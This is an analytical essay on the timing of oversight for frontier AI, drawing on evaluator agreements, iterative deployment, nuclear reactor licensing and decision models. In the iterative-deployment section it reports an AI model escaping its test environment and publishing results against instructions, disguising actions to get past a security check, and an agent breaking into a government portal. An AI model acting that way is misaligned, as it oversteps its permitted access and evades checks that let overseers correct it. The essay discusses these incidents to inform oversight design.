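- Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides intend a longer study in early 2027.
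- Goodfire will analyze the internals of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors have less than employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators until it fired him, accused the company of quietly walking back "an awkward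 overpromise".

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The criticism is right about the promise, but the agreements still give outsiders much more than query access. They cover checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, the evidence outsiders most lack during post-training and internal use.

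### Trade secrets and security

Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators will take valuable research to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions.

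METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore trust METR's judgment more than is ideal, according to Infobae. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

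McCandlish's point about the roadmap is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator who can keep them confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

Outside testing also carries risks. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had reported incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. Casper and colleagues recommend keeping the model on the developer's machines. Auditors could run their analyses remotely, with no way to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on site, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. These safeguards protect weights better than ideas, because an auditor can remember a training method. Casper and colleagues add that employees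 may leak more than auditors, since developers regularly recruit each other's researchers.

### Can an outsider verify a pause?

Anthropic says it postponed a pre-training run from November. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and nobody outside will see the run begin. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk, but that risk only makes the statements in the filing itself more credible.

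Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches notes that the company decides for itself which work qualifies and has named no one to check.

Satellite images can't settle either question, because they don't show what the chips are doing. To verify a delay, an overseer would need the planned start date in writing beforehand, and then records of which jobs ran on which chips. The 14-day rule is harder to verify. Logs could show which projects used the new model, but someone independent would have to judge whether each one counted as safety work.

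### How the lag changes the best place for a check

A developer learns a lot by waiting until a model is finished rather than deciding during pre-training. An overseer without special access learns little by waiting, because it can observe almost nothing between the construction of the data center and the model's release. While the overseer waits, the developer spends money and the model may already be doing harm. Such an overseer does better to check early, using facts such as the size of the data center, than to wait.

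Access makes a later check worthwhile, but only if the information reaches the overseer quickly. Suppose post-training begins 16 weeks before release and information takes 12 weeks to arrive, as it did in Australia. On release day, the overseer knows only what the developer knew after four weeks of post-training. To learn the rest, it would have to delay the release by 12 weeks. If the information took two weeks to arrive, the overseer would know about the first 14 weeks of post-training without delaying the release.

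A check that bars a developer from continuing until the overseer has the evidence can speed up disclosure, because withholding the evidence delays the developer's own model. When disclosure is voluntary, the developer can withhold evidence and continue anyway. The check works only for evidence that the overseer knows to ask for and can verify, and it can't reveal a fault that the developer hasn't noticed.

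Overseers and developers also need to agree on access before training begins. OpenAI took 65 days to get from its September promise to signed agreements, longer than some models spend in testing. If negotiations start only when a model is finished, the developer may be ready to release it before the two sides reach an agreement.

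## Can gradual release and experience with earlier models resolve the dilemma?

Before training, a regulator has no model to examine, but people may have been using its predecessor for months. In iterative deployment, the developer builds up that experience deliberately by releasing a system, watching how people use it, correcting what goes wrong and applying the lessons to the next system.

If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, users can find faults that no test would have revealed, while the model is still too weak for those faults to do much damage. The developer fixes each fault and writes a test for it. When it plans a successor, it knows what went wrong and which safeguards worked, so nobody has to judge the new model from forecasts alone. No single decision is very hard to reverse. If development went this way, the dilemma would be much weaker.

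### From GPT-2 to the present

OpenAI first tried gradual release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse on social media, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the next nine months, in which OpenAI released versions with 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters. Between releases, OpenAI watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation, while four outside institutions studied misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text. OpenAI saw some people discussing misuse but found no sign on public forums that anyone had done more than discuss it.

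OpenAI had already trained all four versions, so it could use these findings to decide when to release them but not how to train them. Its control also weakened over the nine months, because it had described its methods and one group of students published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that holding back the largest version would no longer stop a motivated group from reproducing it.

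OpenAI kept more control over GPT-3. From June 2020, developers used it through an interface the company ran, so OpenAI could observe misuse and cut off access. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often differed from what the company had feared most, which is hard to learn without real users.

In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made gradual release a general strategy for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that deploying weaker systems first would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations. OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, but did not say how anyone would recognise such a shift. In a reply also titled *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined ExxonMobil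 promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. The comparison is a little harsh, since OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* says the company had waited more than six months to deploy GPT-4, but a promise of later caution gives little assurance unless it states what would trigger that caution.

By 2025, OpenAI had a theory to support gradual release. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump and had therefore treated GPT-2 with outsized caution. It now expected a continuous series of systems, with developers learning from each how to make the next one safe. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed this history. He said the release had already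 been iterative, with lessons shared at each step, and feared that under the new account, anyone urging caution would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The release of GPT-2 in 2019 supports Brundage's view. The fears about the model were exaggerated, but OpenAI learned this by releasing small versions first. Someone who remembers only that the fears were exaggerated may wrongly conclude that the next model doesn't need a gradual release.

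OpenAI has since moved towards requiring evidence in advance. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. In November, the company proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Experience with earlier models still counts as evidence, but OpenAI now tries to gather more evidence from smaller training runs and monitored internal use before release.

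### How close this is to Collingridge's remedy

Releasing a hosted model to a few users fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, but publishing a model's weights doesn't, because nobody can recall them. Weights can also become public by accident. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, only for them to leak after 12 days.

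Collingridge wanted people to be able to change their minds about a technology, but iterative deployment leaves only some decisions open to correction. OpenAI said in 2023 that stopping AGI development forever was neither possible nor desirable, so user feedback could change how the company built its next model, but hardly whether it built one. Each release also entrenches the technology. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (thezvi) that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a huge increase in AI spending and brought OpenAI capital.

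### Are the steps small?

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI was doing this, as its new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones.

Progress in 2026 was fast enough to make that a concern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Several releases over those months would divide the gain into smaller steps. Holding a model back for safety has the opposite effect, because the public then encounters a larger change at once.

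An average can also hide a sharp change in one ability or habit, and some abilities have appeared unexpectedly. One example is the model for long-running tasks that OpenAI withdrew from internal use in 2026. Earlier models had given up at the limits of their test environment. OpenAI reports that during one test the new model kept trying for an hour and found a way out. The environment had seemed secure partly because earlier models stopped trying, so their good record was weak evidence that it would contain a more persistent model.

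This limits what a developer can infer from a predecessor. A successor can probably do nearly everything the old model could, so the old model's abilities are a reasonable minimum for the new one. The old model's limits are a much weaker guide to the new model's limits. Good behavior carries over even less reliably, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI itself called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. These lessons are most useful when the developer keeps the same training methods and changes the scale only modestly.

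### Are the failures visible?

A limited number of OpenAI's staff were the first to use the long-running model, under monitoring. In the test from which it escaped, it published its results on a public website, although it had been instructed to share them only inside the company. On another occasion it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised its actions to get past a security check. OpenAI noted that each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

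Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

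This is good evidence for iterative deployment. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, but limited use exposed them while the company could still withdraw the model from everyone who had it. A developer that delayed release until its tests were perfect might never have written tests that caught these failures.

But these failures were unusually easy to see. The model told its user that it was trying to get past the security check. Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that models seem to escape mostly to report that they have finished a task. If a model escaped for some other reason, the developer might never find out. In June, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, and OpenAI took about two months to discover it, even though nobody is known to have hidden the break-in.

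The monitoring of GPT-2 had a similar limitation. Solaiman and colleagues could watch amateurs on public forums, but they acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals, who had the most resources to misuse the model, were much harder to observe. Finding little misuse was therefore reassuring only about amateurs.

### Are the failures survivable?

OpenAI quickly closed the long-running model's public submission, but other people had already seen it. The submission described a faster way to train a small language model, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it, including one by an Anthropic model. This did no obvious harm, but if the model had published something dangerous, pausing the model would not have helped either.

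Developers can reply that they have released many models without a catastrophe. A short calculation shows how little this proves. Suppose each release independently has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that ten releases pass safely is (1 − p)^10. To find the largest risk that is still consistent with such a record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

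Ten safe releases therefore exclude only a risk above about 26% per release. Longer records exclude more:

| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest risk per release not excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

At six major releases a year, 299 releases would take about 50 years.

The 26% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Tests and knowledge of how people use the models may give good reasons to think the risk is much lower. The record is also far more informative about harms that could occur in any conversation, because each use counts as a trial. A billion independent uses without a particular harm would exclude a rate above about three in a billion. But if the danger depends on a new ability, a billion uses of a model that lacks it prove nothing about a successor that has it.

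The calculation also assumes that the releases are equally risky. Suppose the risk doubles with each release and the next one, the eleventh, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The tenth then had a 10% chance, the ninth 5%, and so on. There would still be about an 81% chance that none of the first ten caused a catastrophe. These numbers are invented, but they show that a developer could have had no catastrophes just before a very dangerous release.

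A defender of iterative deployment can reasonably answer that developers also learn from small failures, as airlines learn from near misses. Many such failures occurred in 2026. If serious failures have the same causes as minor ones, a developer can find and remove those causes long before it has made 299 releases. This is a better argument than pointing to the clean record, but it requires the developer to find the causes and act on them in time.

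### Do the lessons arrive before the next step?

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. OpenAI spread the release of four versions of GPT-2 over nine months. In 2025, by contrast, newer models came out before the main trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory had finished.

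Developers can correct a technical fault faster, but the correction may not reach every place that needs it. OpenAI had rebuilt its safeguards for internal use of the long-running model by early July 2026, and the Hugging Face breach came the same month. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on high-risk internal use and frontier RL training until the company expanded it in August. OpenAI seems to have applied the earlier lesson mainly to the setting where the first problem arose.

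Serious incidents change priorities. OpenAI says the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face breach. The extra effort was useful, but much of it came after another company had been harmed.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection in thezvi is that iteration can work if the developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but a developer who repeatedly patches "the marginal issue" is "sitting on a time bomb". He thinks the long-running model's underlying problem was that it would break rules to finish its task. Closing one way out and watching for the next leaves that tendency in place, and a more capable successor will find ways out that the monitor misses. A drop in visible incidents might then mean only that the remaining ones are harder to detect.

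Two OpenAI employees defended the company's response. One, who posts under the name roon, thought it was a good sign that OpenAI had withdrawn a popular system even though this somewhat hampered its own research. Dean Ball, speaking for the company, said the solution was careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality and transparency. Mowshowitz also praised OpenAI for withdrawing the model and publishing a candid report. Neither employee's reply addresses his objection, because a company can be willing to stop and still fix only the symptoms.

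OpenAI's report contains a better answer. The company found that one cause of the model's misbehavior was that it forgot instructions during long sessions, and training it to remember them kept it better behaved for longer. OpenAI also says that improving the model's results on tests derived from real incidents made it behave more safely in use. Replaying old failures can't show how far the improvement extends, though, because OpenAI designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. It would be more convincing to develop the fix using some of the incidents and then test it on different kinds of failure that the developers had set aside.

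Someone deciding whether to let a successor's training begin could ask the developer to list the predecessor's failures, explain what caused each one, and show that the remedy works on cases it wasn't built for. This would make the check much better informed about known problems but add little about abilities the predecessor never had. That is why Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

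### Improving the rules by trial and error

Developers can apply the same method to their safety rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that they should adopt rough if-then commitments early and improve them through use, much as software companies release a simple product and refine it. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, and good evidence about some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, may not exist until a model clearly poses them. Waiting for rigorous rules before regulating would leave development unrestricted, and halting development until the rules were ready could take a very long time.

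Karnofsky attaches two conditions: nobody should mistake these early commitments for the tested procedures of a mature industry, and companies must keep revising them. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

His argument is persuasive because rules suit trial and error better than models do. A company can rewrite a bad rule in a few weeks at little cost. But it may discover that a rule is too weak only after a dangerous model has satisfied it, so this approach also depends on surviving the first mistakes.

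Revision can also weaken a rule, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. That change would look like progress to someone who only counted revisions. Karnofsky's suggestion about open questions is more useful, because a company that removed a safeguard would have to say which question it had answered and with what evidence.

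## What does two-step nuclear reactor licensing show about approving a project in stages?

American regulators have licensed nuclear reactors in stages since the 1950s. They let a company start building before finishing the design, and decide later whether it may run the reactor. The company spends most of its money between the two decisions, so the history of these licenses shows how freely a regulator can refuse a nearly finished project.

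### A permit to build and a license to operate

The two-step rules are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* says that 98% of the nuclear plants operating in the United States got their licenses this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides at both steps. The company first submits a preliminary design, then works out the final one during construction, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*.

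The rule on construction permits, which FindLaw reproduces, allows the NRC to approve construction on incomplete information if it finds that:

- the company has described the proposed design and its main safety features;
- any missing information can reasonably wait, and the company will supply it in its final safety report;
- the company has a research program for every safety feature that still needs one;
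- there is "reasonable assurance" that this research will settle the open safety questions by the planned completion date, and that the plant can run at that site without undue risk to the public.

The permit allows the company to build, but it does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the company asks for that approval and gets it. Before the plant can run, the company must submit the complete safety report, and the NRC must find that the final design gives reasonable assurance of public safety.

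In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of Kemmerer Unit 1, a reactor in Wyoming, with a safety question still open. TerraPower designed the reactor to be cooled by liquid sodium, which will pass its heat to molten salt. Engineers still need to find out how to prevent the two from reacting if a heat exchanger fails. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) lists this among the greatest uncertainties about the plant's hazards. The NRC required the company to report on its research every year as a condition of the permit, and noted that its decision "does not constitute approval of the design".

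In principle, the company bears the financial risk between the two decisions. In the earlier example, a project costs 10 and is worth 12. Suppose the company must spend 7 before it applies to operate. It gains 2 if the regulator approves and loses 7 if the regulator refuses, so starting pays only if the chance of approval is above 78%. A company with serious doubts about safety has good reason not to start. If someone else would refund four-fifths of the loss, starting would pay at any chance above 41%. The risk also hardly deters a company that expects the regulator to approve whatever it has built.

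### The 1961 case

The Supreme Court considered this arrangement in a dispute over a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, gave the Power Reactor Development Company a construction permit in 1956, although the Commission's own expert committee had advised that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, recounts that several unions objected that the reactor would endanger their members' health, safety and property. The Commission held hearings and confirmed the permit in 1959.

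In 1960 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the unions in *International Union of E., R. & M. Wkrs. v. United States*, holding that the Commission had to find the reactor safe when it authorised construction. The Supreme Court reversed this decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). It held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, in which the Commission could leave its definite safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. The Court would not assume that the Commission would exceed its powers at that stage. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, added that the company was building at its own risk and knew it could lose everything it spent.

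Justice William O. Douglas dissented, writing that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The company wants to save its investment, and no agency wants to be responsible for a "white elephant". The agency's reluctance goes beyond the usual sunk-cost problem, because the agency has spent none of its own money. Douglas also showed that Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the problem when Congress was debating the law, but withdrew an amendment on it after another senator assured him that a construction permit and a license were the same thing.

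The majority and Douglas were mostly answering different questions. The majority decided what the law allowed, and it could be right about that even if Douglas was right about how regulators would behave.

The reactor, known as Fermi 1, got its license and started up in 1963. In October 1966 a zirconium plate that the designers had added late in the project as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Some of the fuel melted, but the public wasn't harmed. The accident shows why a regulator has to examine the finished plant, since a review of the original design would not have covered that plate. It doesn't show that the Commission approved the reactor because of the money already spent.

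### Shoreham, Zimmer and Byron

The Shoreham plant on Long Island is the most expensive test of Douglas's warning. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the project in 1966 at a cost of about $75 million and had spent about $5.5 billion by 1989. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC began requiring plans for evacuating the area around each plant. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and the state government supported the county. The NRC still allowed low-power tests in 1985 and granted a full operating license in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar so that the state could close it, and Shoreham never operated commercially.

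Douglas would have predicted the NRC's decision, although the NRC may simply have judged the plant safe. Unlike the NRC, the state had not issued the construction permit, and it answered to the people who lived nearby. But it closed the plant only by agreeing to let the company recover much of its investment through higher electricity prices, so customers bore much of a risk that was supposed to be the company's.

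Jerry Ross and Barry Staw found in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993) that the reasons for continuing the project changed over the 23 years. Early forecasts made the plant look like a good investment. Later, managers had earlier decisions to defend, and eventually the company had invested so much in Shoreham that writing it off threatened bankruptcy. The agreement with the state removed that threat and made it possible to stop. This suggests that a refusal is more credible if the applicant can survive it, though it is hard to separate the causes using one company's history.

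Shoreham's low-power tests also made the reactor radioactive, so dismantling it became much more expensive than it would have been a few years earlier.

The Zimmer plant in Ohio shows that regulators can intervene late. Its owners said it was 97% complete when the NRC halted safety-related construction in November 1982 because of poor quality control. Records were missing for many welds and materials, so the owners could not show that the work was sound without inspecting much of it again. They had spent about $1.7 billion, and the total cost was going to be over $3 billion. In January 1984 they decided to convert the plant to burn coal.

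The burden was on Zimmer's owners to prove to the NRC that the plant was safe, and they had failed to keep the evidence when it was easy to collect. A developer that keeps poor records of its training data and of incidents during RL could face the same difficulty, and it would have a good excuse for asking the regulator to overlook the gap.

In the same month, an NRC licensing board refused an operating license to the Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the plant's quality control. This was the first such refusal. After more inspections and hearings, the board approved the plant later that year.

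About 100 plants began the licensing process and never completed it, according to the NRC, but rising costs and falling demand for electricity explain most of these cases. The NRC doesn't appear ever to have permanently refused to license a finished commercial reactor. That record is consistent with Douglas's warning, but also with companies correcting serious faults during construction because they expected a strict review. The Zimmer and Byron cases suggest that a regulator under this kind of pressure can still impose delay and repairs, which is a much weaker power than refusing a license.

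### Deciding before construction

In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, Part 52, which puts most of the safety review before construction. The NRC (2007) said it aimed to resolve safety and environmental issues early and to encourage standard designs. The nuclear industry liked Part 52 because it made licensing more predictable, but it also achieves much of what Douglas wanted.

Under the process described in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a manufacturer can have a standard design certified for 15 years without naming a site. A company that wants to build then applies for a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. The application needs essentially the same information as an application to operate under Part 50, so the design has to be nearly complete. The license also lists inspections, tests and analyses, and the result the plant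 must achieve in each. When construction ends, the NRC verifies that the plant has achieved these results before allowing it to operate.

This leaves much less to argue about at the end. The NRC allows a hearing after construction only if an opponent can show that the plant has not met one of the criteria. Someone who thinks the criteria themselves are inadequate has to file a separate petition.

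The main test of Part 52 is a pair of reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC certified their design, the AP1000, in January 2006 and issued the combined licenses in February 2012. The owners expected to spend about $14 billion and open the reactors in 2016 and 2017, but they spent more than $30 billion and opened them in 2023 and 2024. Another company began building two AP1000 reactors in South Carolina under the same kind of license and abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

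Settling the safety questions early did not prevent enormous overruns. The builders were inexperienced, they started before the detailed engineering was finished, and the reactor's manufacturer went bankrupt. But early approval did give inspectors fixed safety criteria to enforce. In 2021, NRC inspectors found that builders at Vogtle had not kept some safety-related electrical cables far enough apart, and the owners had to correct this before they could load fuel. The inspectors did not have to debate the required distance, because the NRC had approved it years before.

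Detailed criteria also cause trouble because a company needs the NRC's permission to change the most tightly controlled parts of a certified design, even if the change is trivial. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports the agency's view that some of Vogtle's requests for such changes "may not have been important to safety". A short list of criteria that bear directly on safety would avoid many of these requests.

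### The rules in 2026

The NRC has added a third set of rules, Part 53, for a wider range of reactor technologies. It took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 is optional and leaves Parts 50 and 52 in place. Part 53 keeps the two-step route as an option. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Finality of construction permits*, a Part 53 construction permit also approves no design feature unless the applicant requests that approval.

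Companies planning new kinds of reactors have returned to construction permits, probably because their designs are not complete enough for a combined license. According to the NRC (2026), Kemmerer was the first commercial reactor it had approved for construction in nearly a decade. The Tennessee Valley Authority has since received a permit for a small reactor at Clinch River but has announced no construction date, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*. In November the chemical company Dow announced a permit for four reactors at Long Mott in Texas. Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit* reports that Dow still has engineering to finish and may consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027.

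A permit that arrives this early can still influence a project at little cost. Kemmerer is further along. New Atlas' *US approves first next-gen nuclear reactor in a decade* notes that work on the non-nuclear parts began in 2024, before the NRC approved the rest. All three projects still need an operating license, so none has yet tested the second decision.

Deadlines may put a new kind of pressure on that decision. A 2025 executive order set 18-month deadlines for decisions on both construction and operation, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new rules, in force since December 3, that also set strict deadlines for contested hearings. Deadlines protect companies from endless review, and they need not weaken safety if the agency refuses applicants whose evidence is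 incomplete when time runs out. But an agency that wants to avoid leaving an expensive plant unused will be tempted to approve it.

### How a model in training differs from a reactor

Reactor licensing is an imperfect comparison for AI because it depends on several conditions that do not fully hold for a frontier model.

| | Reactor | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What a regulator can examine beforehand | A design whose main behavior engineers can calculate | A training plan, which does not reveal what the model will be able or inclined to do |
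| When serious harm becomes possible | After the company loads fuel and starts the reactor | By degrees, from theft of the weights in pre-training to the model's own actions in RL |
| Time between the two decisions | Several years | Months |
| What a refusal leaves | A building with few other uses | A base model the developer can retrain, and chips it can use for something else |
| Who might pay for a refusal | Shareholders, and often electricity customers | Mainly investors |

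Before anyone applied for a commercial license, physicists understood nuclear fission well enough to calculate how much heat a core would produce and how much radioactive material it would contain. Accidents still surprised them, as at Fermi 1, but they knew what the worst hazard was and where it would be. Before pre-training, an AI developer can forecast the model's loss and perhaps some test scores. An NRC official can find reasonable assurance that research will settle by 2031 how sodium reacts with salt. Nobody could honestly find the same assurance that research will settle, by the end of a model's training, whether the model will behave well, because models have become better at recognising the tests meant to settle it.

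The difference in when harm can begin matters more for the timing of a check. A reactor without fuel doesn't endanger the public, so the NRC can leave its final decision until the end of construction. A model has no single equivalent of fuelling, but the closest is when it first gets tools that could affect computers outside its test environment, which usually happens during RL. A second approval that came only before public release would have been too late to prevent the breaches of Hugging Face and the Australian government portal. For two-step licensing to work for AI, a developer would need something like an operating license before giving a capable model those tools. The developer could then start with few tools and limited connections, much as a reactor first runs at low power.

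The NRC's methods are also too slow to copy directly. Its staff took almost 18 months to review the Kemmerer application and considered that fast. Developers can train and release a frontier model in less time, so a regulator would have to review evidence while training continued.

Douglas's warning also applies to AI, but the pressure on the second decision would come more from competition than from money already spent. A developer that fails the second check can usually keep its base model and try again, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so a refusal is less likely to produce a white elephant. The Long Island Lighting Company had a local monopoly, so its customers could not leave while it argued with the county, but an AI developer may lose customers to a rival within weeks. A regulator may also worry about giving a foreign company the lead.

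### What AI regulators could borrow

Granting a first approval that doesn't guarantee later ones transfers well to AI. A regulator could allow a training run to begin while stating that this approves neither the finished model nor its release. As at Kemmerer, the approval could list the unanswered questions, specify who will research them and by when, and require reports along the way. The regulator could then admit at the start what it doesn't know, without banning the run or vouching for its result.

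As Douglas pointed out, the first approval is in effect a license if developers expect to get the second regardless. The regulator can make refusal more believable by giving the second decision to people who did not make the first, and by ensuring that the developer bears the loss if the project is refused. The second condition is easier to meet in AI than in nuclear power, because AI companies have no captive customers to bill for an abandoned model. That would change if a government came to depend on a developer so heavily that it would rescue the company.

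Writing acceptance criteria before the money is spent also transfers, but some criteria will work much better than others. Vogtle's inspectors could check cables against a design that the NRC had already found safe. A trained model has no such design to compare it with. The equipment and software around the model do. Before an RL run begins, for example, a regulator could require that:

- independent testers try to reach the internet from the training environment and fail;
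- a simulated escape triggers an alert within a set number of minutes;
- the automatic stop then halts the run without waiting for a person to decide.

The third test might well have caught the fault that left OpenAI's staff unsure whether to stop a run in September 2026. Passing all three tests would provide little evidence about what the model itself can do, so a developer would still need a broader argument, such as a safety case.

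AI regulators should not copy Part 52's limits on later objections. Those limits are reasonable when engineers understand the main hazards before construction and all that remains is to check whether the builders followed the plan. With a model, the most important discovery may be an ability that nobody thought to write a criterion for, so a regulator should be able to add a criterion during training when new evidence justifies it. This makes approval less predictable for developers, who could fairly ask the regulator in return to identify the evidence and explain why the original criteria don't cover it.

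## What do value-of-information and real-options models say about when to check?

A regulator that can refuse a later approval, or add a condition during training, will sometimes delay or block an AI model that would have done no harm. To judge whether that drawback is acceptable, economists can use value-of-information models, which estimate the value of having evidence before making a decision, and real-options models, which estimate the value of being able to decide later.

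### What evidence is worth

The value of information is how much evidence improves a decision on average, so evidence that could not change the decision has no value.

In an example with invented numbers, a planned model has a 10% chance of being unacceptable, in which case it does harm worth 100 and brings no benefit. Otherwise it brings a benefit of 20. Going ahead is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 on average, and stopping is worth nothing, so the decision-maker should go ahead. A perfect test, run before any harm occurs, would let the decision-maker stop the model only if it is unacceptable, which would raise the average to 18. The test is therefore worth 10.

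Now suppose the only available test raises an alarm for 30% of unacceptable models and 20% of acceptable ones. After an alarm, the chance that the model is unacceptable rises from 10% to about 14%. Going ahead is still worth about 2.9, so the test is worthless because a sensible decision-maker would ignore the alarm. A rule that made the developer stop after every alarm would do more harm than good. Information can't have negative value to someone free to ignore it, but a precautionary check can, because the developer has to obey the result.

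### Comparing four checks

A simple formula gives the value of a check at any stage:

value = p·d·c·H − (1 − p)·f·B − K

- p is the chance that the model is unacceptable.
- d is the detection rate, the share of unacceptable models that the check catches.
- c is the share of the harm that stopping at that stage would still prevent.
- H is the harm an unacceptable model would do.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable models that the check stops.
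- B is the benefit lost when the check stops an acceptable model.
- K is the cost of running the check.

The table keeps p = 0.1, H = 100 and B = 20, and sets K to zero. The other numbers are also invented and follow the usual assumption that knowledge rises and control falls during development.

| Check | d | f | c | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
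| During training | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Before release | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| After release | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The check before release has the highest value because it prevents as much harm as the check during training and raises fewer false alarms. This result depends heavily on c. If a model can do so much damage during RL and internal use that stopping it before release prevents only 30% of the harm, the value of the check before release falls to 1.8, and the check during training is best. The two checks have equal value when c before release is 0.5. The result also depends on the detection rates, which may hardly rise between training and release for a danger such as concealed misbehavior.

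If H is 1,000, even the check before training is worth 26.4, compared with 52.2 for the check during training and 53.1 for the one before release. Greater harm can therefore justify an early check even when a single later check would be worth more.

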